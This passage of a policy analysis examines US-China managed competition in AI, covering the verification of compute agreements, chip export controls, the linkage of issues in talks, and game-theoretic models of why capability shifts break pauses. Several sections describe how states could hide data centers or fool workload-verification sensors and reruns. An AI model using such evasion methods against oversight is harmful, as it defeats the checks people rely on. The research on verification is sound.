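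- Drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology are hard to distinguish and have uses everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", and the only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, with its serious verification problems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Inspectors would have to examine a system's code to determine its purpose, and a government that let them do so might reveal much else about its forces and industries. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, but it is consistent with Sullivan's view of algorithms and dual use. Vaynman and Volpe recommend agreements that limit behavior instead of capabilities. Under a ban on causing blackouts, for example, governments would need to observe only what a rival does, but they could respond only after the damage had occurred.

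A technology can move into or out of the dead zone. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, in large part because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted to inspect both missile and space facilities, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the space rockets had become larger and the missiles had moved into hardened silos. American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, so Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Most recent work on AI verification is in effect a search for a similarly visible part of AI, usually the chips.

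### What hardware can reveal, and how ready the methods are

Large numbers of AI chips use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. These sites stand out because they have a large cooling plant on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt threshold is based largely on one image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one.

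These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried to hide one. Public records are of limited help. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

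Rudd's "verify" alone would probably detect a very large undeclared data center, but not a modest one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work because so few companies make the essential parts, but they do not examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's tracking.

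Finding the chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six mostly independent ways to check: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, programs for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Rudd's principle is one of the six.

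The sensor method might let rivals check each other without exposing secrets. The operator first declares what its chips have been doing, preferably in a form that keeps the contents confidential. A small cluster of computers, which both countries have physically secured, reruns samples of that work to see whether they give the claimed results. Power meters then show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the site could have done. If the figures match, the site had little computing left for a hidden training run, and the inspectors have confirmed this without taking a copy of the model. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the chance of detection without revealing much else.

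This kind of verification is not ready. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews could offer some assurance fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. They expect that states could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Open problems include detecting code written to fool the rerun and building enclosures that reveal tampering. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are somewhat more optimistic and think that serious effort could make rules for data centers verifiable within a few years. They consider AI in weapons and mobile devices much harder to verify, which is a problem for any agreement on military AI.

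Research in 2026 has moved from outlines toward experiments. Cloud companies already sell chips that can prove cryptographically what software they are running. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the gap between these chips and ones that could resist a government with physical access to them "remains substantial but is narrowing". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the single link between a data center's clusters and the outside world, so that neither country has to trust a processor the other has made. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), published in November, reports measurements of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200, including when training was hidden inside work declared as the routine running of a model. This is the right kind of test, but it doesn't show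 whether the method would work in a data center with 100,000 chips whose owner has had a year to practice deceiving the sensor.

NIPP objects to the whole approach because it considers AI a general-purpose capability that should not be counted and capped like a class of weapons. This is a strong argument against counting models but a weaker one against counting chips, since NIPP itself describes the rivalry as a contest over industrial inputs. A harder problem is that chip counts are becoming a less reliable measure of dangerous capability. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, so an agreement would have to cover ever smaller sites, which satellites miss.

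### From parallel measures to inspected limits

Sheehan's proposal avoids most of these problems because it requires very little. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants "parallel" discussions and actions. Each country would test its models and restrain its developers for its own reasons and tell the other what it was doing, but would never make a safety measure conditional on the other doing the same. A government that would take the precaution anyway loses nothing if its rival is lying, so it does not need to verify the rival's claims.

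Parallel measures stop being enough when a precaution puts a side at a disadvantage unless its rival takes it too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause as well. Agreements can therefore be arranged in steps, each requiring more restraint than the last and usually more verification.

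| Rung | Example | What the other side has to check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel measures | Each country tests its own models before release | Nothing | Available now |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident and a common format for test reports | Whether the practice is real, from documents, expert contacts and tests of released models | Available now, but easy to fake in part |
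| Limits on acts | No peacetime attacks that cut off electricity | The damage, and who caused it | Damage is easy to see; attribution is uncertain |
| Declared data centers | A list of every site above 10 megawatts | Whether a large site is missing | Largely possible by satellite, unless a state hides the site |
| Verified use | Proof that a listed site ran only the work it declared | What the chips did, without seeing the model | Needs research and trials |
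| Inspected limits | A cap on the size of training runs | Where nearly all advanced chips are, and what they are doing | Inspectors are possible now; the full system does not exist |

Rudd's principle is enough for the first four rungs, though some doubt remains about attribution and hidden sites. The last two rungs require each country to let the other's people or devices into its data centers. MacCarthy and Schonander would stay near the bottom of the ladder, and they reject even shared norms as a goal for the talks.

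Each higher rung requires more verification, but the risk to secrets may not rise with it. That risk is probably greatest on the fifth rung, where companies continue their most valuable work while being monitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, would require countries to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and to let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. An idle chip reveals nothing about a company's models, but it also earns nothing, and neither government is likely to accept that loss without a serious fright.

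Governments sometimes accept intrusive inspection by a rival they distrust. In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make this possible. At such moments, states that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Washington and Beijing look more like the states that had expected deception, so if they ever agree to a formal limit on AI, they may need intensive verification measures at short notice.

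There is good reason to develop verification tools before anyone agrees to use them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP wants national AI institutes to work together on verification technology. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar during the Cold War, when they tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions in a Joint Verification Experiment. An AI version could use a small cluster of older chips with no secrets on it. Each country's engineers would try to hide a training run from the other's sensors, so both governments would learn how much the sensors miss.

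## What stays open to competition, and whether it can be kept apart from the talks

Managed competition leaves most of AI open to rivalry. Each government may try to build better models, withhold its best chips, recruit the best engineers and sell its systems to the rest of the world. The framework works only if the two governments can compete in these ways and still hold useful talks about bioweapons or AI agents that escape human control. American chip controls are the main test, because Washington regards them as ordinary competition while Beijing calls them coercion.

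### The competitive field

Sullivan's *The Tech High Ground* (2026) gives his fullest account of what the United States should compete over. In 2025 he talked about winning a race to the most powerful AI, but here he plays down the idea of a finish line and expects the contest to continue indefinitely. He thinks Americans have concentrated on breakthroughs while Beijing has worked on production, wide adoption and control of inputs that other countries need, such as processed rare earths. An American company could therefore have the best model in the world while China got more use out of AI.

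Sullivan wants to protect the American lead in chips and frontier models. He also wants immigration rules that let foreign scientists and engineers come to the United States and stay, since many engineers in key areas of AI are from other countries. He is more worried about military adoption. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Pentagon bureaucracy, Congress and the big defense contractors slow the American military down, and that China's military is probably better placed to adopt AI quickly.

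The two countries also compete over whose systems other countries use. China sells developing countries packages of telecommunications equipment, cloud services and surveillance systems with cheap financing, and its companies give away open-weight models. Sullivan wants Washington to help finance American alternatives. He fears that China would pressure countries that depend on its AI over what their citizens say, as it pressured the National Basketball Association in 2019 after a team manager supported protesters in Hong Kong.

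Some subjects are open to both competition and cooperation. Sullivan wants the United States to lead in writing standard tests for AI models, and proponents of cooperation want to discuss the same kind of tests with China. Test results may one day influence which country's models a hospital in Brazil buys, so even talks about testing involve some rivalry.

### Sullivan's case for chip controls

Sullivan argues that the most powerful AI will give its owner military and intelligence advantages, along with new means of economic coercion. Building it takes advanced chips, over which the United States has some control. China could use such AI against America and its allies, so he thinks Washington should not supply the chips. He compares the chips to jet engines and hypersonic missiles, which the United States left China to develop for itself.

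He thinks competition between major powers now looks like this. China, too, restricts exports where it has the advantage, as it did with rare earth magnets. In *The Tech High Ground*, he also answers the complaint that the controls backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. He says Chinese leaders had already made that a top priority and were spending heavily on it before the controls existed.

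Labenz, the podcast's host, compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor, after which Japan decided to fight while it still could. Chinese leaders who hear Americans call chips the new oil might feel similarly trapped. Sullivan replied that he had seen no sign of Beijing deciding to go to war over chips. He also saw a tension in the argument, because people who make it usually claim that the controls don't work. The tension is weaker than he suggests, because controls that fail to stop China can still convince its leaders that America is hostile.

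### How small the yard is

Sullivan describes the controls as a small yard with a high fence, but Labenz thought their scope had grown. By his account, supporters first wanted to keep chips out of advanced military systems, then hoped to stop China from building frontier models at all. More recently, one prominent analyst hoped the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. That aim concerns the whole economy, and Labenz asked whether an ordinary Chinese person might conclude that America wanted to deny them an AI doctor.

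Sullivan accepted part of this. He said large language models had changed the Biden administration's thinking about what belonged inside the yard. He also argued that Chinese technology companies have such deep ties to the military that Washington cannot sell them chips for one purpose and withhold them for another. He denied that the controls were meant to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients, or that they would. When Labenz returned to the ten-to-one figure, Sullivan said he did not know how AI workers were relevant and went back to the importance of leading at the frontier.

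This answer leaves much of the challenge unresolved. Washington may control only a "small" number of products, but withholding them can still have wide effects. The same chip can run a model for a weapons laboratory or a hospital, and if Washington cannot separate the two uses, it restricts both. The military risk may well justify doing so, but a policy that also restricts civilian uses is not narrow.

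The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, gives an example that supports Labenz. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is used mainly to run finished models, so the ban affected everyday AI services more directly than the earlier controls did. The essay also contradicts Sullivan on military ties, describing the companies behind China's most advanced models as civilian firms with few or no links to the armed forces.

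Washington has loosened the controls as well as tightened them. In December 2025 Trump agreed to license sales of the H200, a better Nvidia chip, a decision Sullivan called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reports that exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, and that the US government would take 25 percent of the price. The commentary defended the decision on the ground that AI progress had stalled. Six weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos, which had found previously unknown software flaws, and this weakens that defense.

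In November 2026 the Commerce Department again expanded its chip restrictions, which began as limits on what China could buy. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers abroad, and the new rule requires a license for advanced chips in any data center that provides them with significant computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

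### Linkage and separate tracks

A government can use linkage as a reward, by offering a concession on one subject to get something on another, or as a punishment, by withholding cooperation on one subject because it is angry about another. In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay a vote on SALT II, a treaty to limit nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The treaty was no worse for America than it had been a month earlier, but the invasion had made it politically impossible to ratify.

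The opposite approach is to negotiate each subject on a separate track, with its own officials and agenda. A quarrel on one track is not supposed to stop work on the others. This protects cooperation, but the negotiators on each track have little to trade.

Rudd wants negotiators to be able to trade one subject off against another, which is linkage, but he also wants a list of areas where cooperation continues regardless, which requires separate tracks. The two are compatible if senior officials bargain once over the whole arrangement and then leave the cooperative areas alone. But officials with the authority to make that bargain could also suspend part of it.

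The two governments have also started from different ideas of what the AI talks are for. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans treated the earlier round under Biden as a specialized channel for managing risk, while China seemed to see it as one of the pillars of the relationship, much like the climate talks. That gave Beijing a reason to continue the talks when relations were good, but also made them an obvious thing to suspend when relations were bad.

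### Why most proponents reject "chips for safety"

The most discussed form of linkage in AI is "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease chip controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer says the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024, and concentrate on risks that both sides have an interest in managing. If that interest is real, China already has reason to test models for dangerous biological capabilities and needs no concession in return. Offering one might even encourage Beijing to withhold precautions it would otherwise have taken. The exchange would also favor China, because chips stay useful for years after delivery, while China could abandon a promise about testing within weeks.

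MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept off the agenda of the safety talks. They say China should not use the talks to get better chips, and the United States should not use them to hold back Chinese AI. They reject a deal in which Beijing would restrict its open models in return for more powerful chips.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, also wants the talks to exclude export controls, but for a different reason. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the May 2026 summit, he argues that Beijing will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He puts China eight months behind and expects it to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If Washington closes the loopholes in its controls, he argues, the gap could grow to 18 or 24 months. In his view,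 China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would keep to them for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

McGuire's talks and controls are therefore only nominally separate, because the controls are meant to produce concessions that China would eventually make in the talks. His theory has some support. Rudd observed that China has tended to want joint governance when it was behind, and Bessent said in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

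But a country can want talks and still refuse limits. For decades Beijing has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons, arguing that the American and Russian arsenals are much larger. If weakness made China want arms control, it would have sought negotiations throughout that period. McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. A wider American lead in AI would probably confirm that suspicion.

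Anthropic makes another argument for tight controls, according to Domino Theory. If Chinese models catch up, the company says, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less. Paul Triolo replied that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage from harsher controls.

### The serious argument for a trade

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023 and has since changed his mind about their value. As he told The Wire China in May 2026, they had left China only about six months behind. He had just spent eight days there, and people kept bringing up AI safety before he did. (His Chinese translator warned him that this was an elite conversation and that the Communist Party had little wish to slow down.)

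Mallaby mainly fears an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, because criminals and terrorists would certainly obtain it. He wants both governments to review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and to keep the most dangerous ones closed. He would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he thinks loosening them is worth considering if it would secure such an agreement.

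Mallaby's argument is better than the usual case for trading chips for safety because he asks China for a major concession. Testing models requires little of a government and benefits it directly. But Chinese companies have won users around the world by releasing open-weight models, and Beijing would reasonably expect something in return for giving that up. Talks on separate tracks cannot secure a concession that large, which is partly why MacCarthy and Schonander don't ask for one.

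Mallaby admits that Beijing may restrict dangerous models anyway, to protect Chinese networks, in which case Washington would be making concessions it didn't need to make. He answers that China might keep a dangerous model off its own internet while letting it spread abroad.

Chip sales may also be losing their value as a concession. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to develop its own chips. Washington would probably have to offer something much better, and McGuire expects the best chips to matter more as training runs grow. It therefore makes most sense to keep the trade in reserve, in case China becomes willing to discuss open weights and has not already decided to restrict them.

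### Whether new restrictions wreck the talks

Xiao asks both governments not to add new restrictions just before a dialogue, but she does not ask Washington to lift its controls before talking. She also criticizes Beijing, and counts a Chinese warning about a supposed backdoor in Anthropic's Claude as part of the same cycle of retaliation.

A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology, according to a September column in Jewish World Review. The column advises keeping the talks separate from the economic contest.

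The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. This was almost exactly what Xiao advised against. China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

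The meeting was nevertheless friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Afterward, Bessent said the leaders' understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

Talks have followed earlier chip controls. Washington introduced its first sweeping controls in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. Each time, Biden and Xi met within six weeks and agreed to restart talks that Beijing had suspended. Beijing has more often answered chip controls with trade measures. In December 2024, for instance, it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States a day after Washington tightened the controls again.

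New restrictions have not stopped leaders from meeting or agreeing on general statements, so a strict version of the Chinese argument is hard to defend. But Xiao is mainly concerned about technical work, which is more fragile. Restrictions may affect what the two sides discuss more than whether they meet, as at Geneva in 2024.

### What stopped earlier talks, and what restarted them

Beijing has suspended official talks with Washington twice in recent years, both times over Taiwan. On August 5, 2022, days after Pelosi's visit to the island, it cancelled three sets of military talks. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. On July 17, 2024, it said it would not hold another round of arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

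| Talks | Trigger | How long they stopped | What restarted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Just over three months | Biden and Xi's meeting in Bali, November 2022 |
| Military | Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | 15 months until the two sides agreed to resume; 20 until the maritime talks met | Biden and Xi's meeting at Woodside, November 2023 |
| Arms control | Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | No clear resumption by late 2026 | Nuclear contacts revived around the Trump–Xi summits |

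Beijing suspended the climate talks even though they had nothing to do with Taiwan and it said it took climate change seriously. It probably did so because Washington valued the talks and suspending them would do China little immediate harm. By contrast, three weeks after the suspensions, Chinese regulators signed an agreement letting American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without it, those companies risked losing their listings. Talks seem to have been safest when stopping them would quickly hurt China.

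The military talks took longer to restart, partly because Beijing linked them to US sanctions on General Li Shangfu. Washington had imposed these in 2018 over Russian weapons purchases and kept them when he became defense minister in 2023. Beijing refused to let him meet his American counterpart formally while the sanctions remained. Beijing removed Li as minister that October, and the two countries agreed to resume the talks the next month. Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* lists arms control among the other subjects the two leaders agreed to keep discussing.

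The arms control talks had produced only one meeting, in November 2023, when Beijing suspended them over US arms sales to Taiwan, according to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). The State Department replied that China had chosen not to pursue efforts to manage strategic risks (Space War, 2024). *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) suggests that disappointing results in official and unofficial talks also played a part. If so, the arms sales gave Beijing a convenient reason to leave talks it did not find useful.

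By autumn 2026 the United States and China were discussing nuclear weapons again. Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). It is not clear whether these discussions revive the consultations that Beijing broke off.

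Biden and Xi did reach one AI agreement while those consultations were suspended, a statement on human control of nuclear weapons four months after Beijing's announcement. Its subject was closely related to that of the consultations, but it did not commit China to any further meetings.

Cooperation can also fade without a formal suspension. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says that strategic competition has derailed official work on nuclear security, although the two countries opened a joint center for it outside Beijing ten years ago. Experts still meet there for unofficial (Track 2) talks.

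### What can be insulated

These cases suggest that AI talks are most likely to survive a crisis when they are routine, attract little publicity and give both sides something they would miss at once. Incident alerts and shared fixes for open-source software fit this description fairly well, and comparing test methods fits it partly. In a somewhat encouraging Cold War precedent, American and Soviet naval officers met yearly from 1972 to discuss incidents at sea, and continued to do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the ratification of SALT II.

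Talks on military AI are much harder to keep separate from the competition, because they would involve the same armed forces that are preparing to fight over Taiwan. Limits on open-weight models or training runs cannot really be negotiated separately, because they would change who is winning the competition. Each government would weigh them against chips even if chips were not on the agenda.

To insulate the subjects that can be kept apart from the rivalry, each side would have to give up some tempting moves. Washington would need to stop using safety meetings to press China on open models, and avoid announcing new controls in the days before technical experts meet. Beijing would need to take its complaints about chips to the trade talks and staff the safety meetings with people who can discuss testing. Both could promise to keep the incident channel open even if they suspended everything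 else.

The American half of this is hard to guarantee. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that a White House adviser threatened further tightening if the most advanced chips were found to have reached China, and that a senior Republican expected both parties to support chip legislation in the next Congress. A president can choose when the Commerce Department publishes a rule but has much less control over when Congress votes. Restraint on chips also would not help with Taiwan, which set off both suspensions and is beyond the control of either government's AI officials.

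## Why fast capability shifts strain agreements between rivals

A shift in AI capability can undermine an agreement from within because it changes what each government would gain by breaking it. This can happen even if both governments were sincere when they signed and understand each other well. Disputes over chips and Taiwan are different because they interrupt talks from outside.

### The commitment problem

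War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. A common explanation for why they miss it is that each misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thought this explained some wars badly. In 1939 British leaders were becoming more certain of Hitler's aims, and the more they learned, the less willing they were to accommodate him. Powell, a political scientist, traced many wars to another cause: a side that expects to be weaker tomorrow may not believe the promises it hears today. His argument runs as follows:

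1. Two states share benefits worth 1 in every period. State 1 is weak but rising, and state 2 is strong for now.
2. State 2 could use force today to secure a share of all future benefits, although force would destroy some of them.
3. To prevent this, state 1 must offer at least as much as state 2 could secure by force. It can give up everything in the current period and promise more later.
4. By then state 1 will be able to secure a large share for itself, so nobody believes a promise to accept less.
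5. If the believable part of the offer is worth less than using force, state 2 acts while it still can.

In symbols, bargaining fails when:

*d* × *M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

*B* is the present value of all the benefits, *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what each state could secure by force at a given time, and *d* is the weight a state puts on the next period compared with this one. Agreements fail when the left side, which measures how much state 1's power grows in one period, exceeds the right side, which is what the two states together save by not fighting.

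If states are patient and the winner of a war takes everything, Powell's condition reduces to Δ(1 − *c*) > *c*, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *c* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, the rising state's chance of winning has to increase by more than 25 percentage points before its rival would rather fight now. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to make the rival prefer war.

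This is reassuring about a deliberate nuclear war between the United States and China. But a government that fears its rival's AI has less destructive options, such as sabotaging a data center or abandoning an agreement and racing. On a loose reading of the formula, if acting destroyed only 5 percent of the benefits, a shift of just over five points would be enough to motivate it. The commitment problem in AI therefore seems more likely to produce broken agreements and covert attacks than a planned war.

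An incident channel does little about this because it corrects misunderstandings, and there may be none here. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, argues that both states know the rising state's guarantee "would be worthless" once that state is dominant.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work on states that bargain over a source of military power, such as strategic territory. Fearon found that they can avoid war if each concession changes the balance only slightly, because they can bargain again after every step. A sudden jump in power can disrupt this step-by-step bargaining. Advanced chips are a similar source of power. Governments could probably keep adjusting an agreement to steady progress in AI, but they might have no time to do so if one country's systems began to improve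 themselves.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply Powell's reasoning to a promise Washington might want to make: that it would never use overwhelming AI to threaten another country's survival. The two main obstacles they see are that penalties that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger, and that its leaders or their aims could change. Spending money now to demonstrate goodwill proves little, because a government planning aggression would gladly spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Reputation also does little to guarantee the promise, since a country that no longer needs the rest of the world has little reason to care what others think of it.

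Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic conditions. Beijing might doubt that such an advantage is possible, or expect to catch up eventually. In that case, even partial reassurance could keep it from extreme action.

### A worked game

A simple repeated game with invented numbers illustrates how a capability shift can break an agreement that used to work. Two governments have agreed to restrain some kind of AI work, and in each round, each either complies or secretly cheats.

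- *R* is what each government gets per round while both comply.
- *T* is what a cheater gets per round while the other side still complies.
- *P* is what each gets per round once both are racing.
- *d* is the weight on the next round.
- *k* is the number of rounds before the other side notices. After that, both race forever.

Complying forever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth [*T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *P* × *d*^*k*]/(1 − *d*), which is *T* for *k* rounds and *P* from then on. Complying is at least as good when:

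*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

Suppose *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *T* = 5. The threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. With *d* = 0.9, the agreement holds even if cheating goes unnoticed for six rounds, because 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53, which is above the threshold. If a capability shift then makes a secret lead much more valuable and raises *T* to 11, the threshold becomes 0.8, and the agreement tolerates only two rounds of undetected cheating. Inspectors who need four rounds to detect cheating were fast enough before the shift but are too slow after it.

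Fast progress can also shorten the time governments expect the contest to last. If each round carries a 20 percent chance that the contest ends, perhaps because one side wins, the weight a government gives the next round falls from 0.9 to 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8).

| Gain from cheating (*T*) | Threshold | Rounds of cheating tolerated at *d* = 0.9 | Rounds tolerated at *d* = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
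| 11 | 0.8 | 2 | None |

In the bottom right case the agreement fails even if the other side notices after a single round.

The two governments in this game are identical, so it cannot show how the losing side behaves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game with the same 20 percent chance of ending each round, starting from the fifth. Players chose between safe development, which cost them a little and moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The final prize was 100, compared with 4 for each round. The paper reports that falling behind pushed players toward the unsafe choice. Rivals may therefore need to watch for cheating most closely when one of them has just fallen behind.

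The worked game's most important omission is shared danger. If racing could cause a disaster that hurts the cheater too, *T* is lower. For example, if any racing costs both sides an expected 6 points per round, *T* falls from 11 to 5 and *P* from 1 to −5, so the threshold drops to 0.2. With *d* = 0.9, the agreement would then survive 15 rounds of undetected cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But a danger only restrains leaders who believe in it, and the two governments may disagree about its size.

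The game is also too optimistic in assuming that the victim can always answer cheating by racing. If a few rounds of secret work gave the cheater a permanent advantage, its payoff would never fall to *P*, and no amount of patience would make compliance worthwhile.

### How a pause can expire

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) shows that an agreement can weaken even while both sides keep it. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader, which is close to Sullivan's October 2026 estimate of the US lead. Both sides agree to pause work on more capable AI models, but they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.

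In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader. After a year of honest compliance it would need about 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it would have many more chips. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on. Closer monitoring can make up for this, but neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. In the example, the monitoring needed reaches that spending limit nearly 19 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

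Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable for almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan's main target is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. The proposed pause would last five years, well beyond any of these limits.

Gan stresses that the national payoffs are assumptions, so the model's exact figures in months mean little. The model also includes the financial cost of monitoring but not what inspectors might learn. In the main example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the longer race, because the leader restarts and reaches the most advanced AI first. How soon the follower overtakes therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan's underlying point, that a limit on models gets harder to enforce if the chips for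 breaking it keep accumulating, still seems sound.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

How large *T* becomes depends on how AI develops. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) try to make assumptions about this explicit in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", impressive in some fields and weak in others. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adoption. With two possible answers to each, the three questions give eight possible worlds.

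| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What it would be like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race crossed with a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American monopoly |
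| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread systems abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest like the one over 5G |

Experts disagree on where the real world is heading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, which favors the first four worlds. On copying, Brandt and Segal surveyed more than 350 people for the Council on Foreign Relations in spring 2026 (*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). About 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, 54 percent expected dozens, and very few chose the middle. China's intentions are mixed. According to Brookings' *China is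 running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

Washington also influences which world it ends up in. Sullivan and Feldman note that export controls can make catching up harder. If the controls succeed while China keeps racing, the rivalry moves from World Three toward World One, where a lead is worth more and cheating is more tempting. The controls may still be justified, but the case for them should include this drawback.

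### Managed competition in the superintelligence worlds

Sullivan and Feldman designed the worlds to test American strategy. The same worlds can be used to test managed competition's red lines, incident channels and areas set aside for cooperation.

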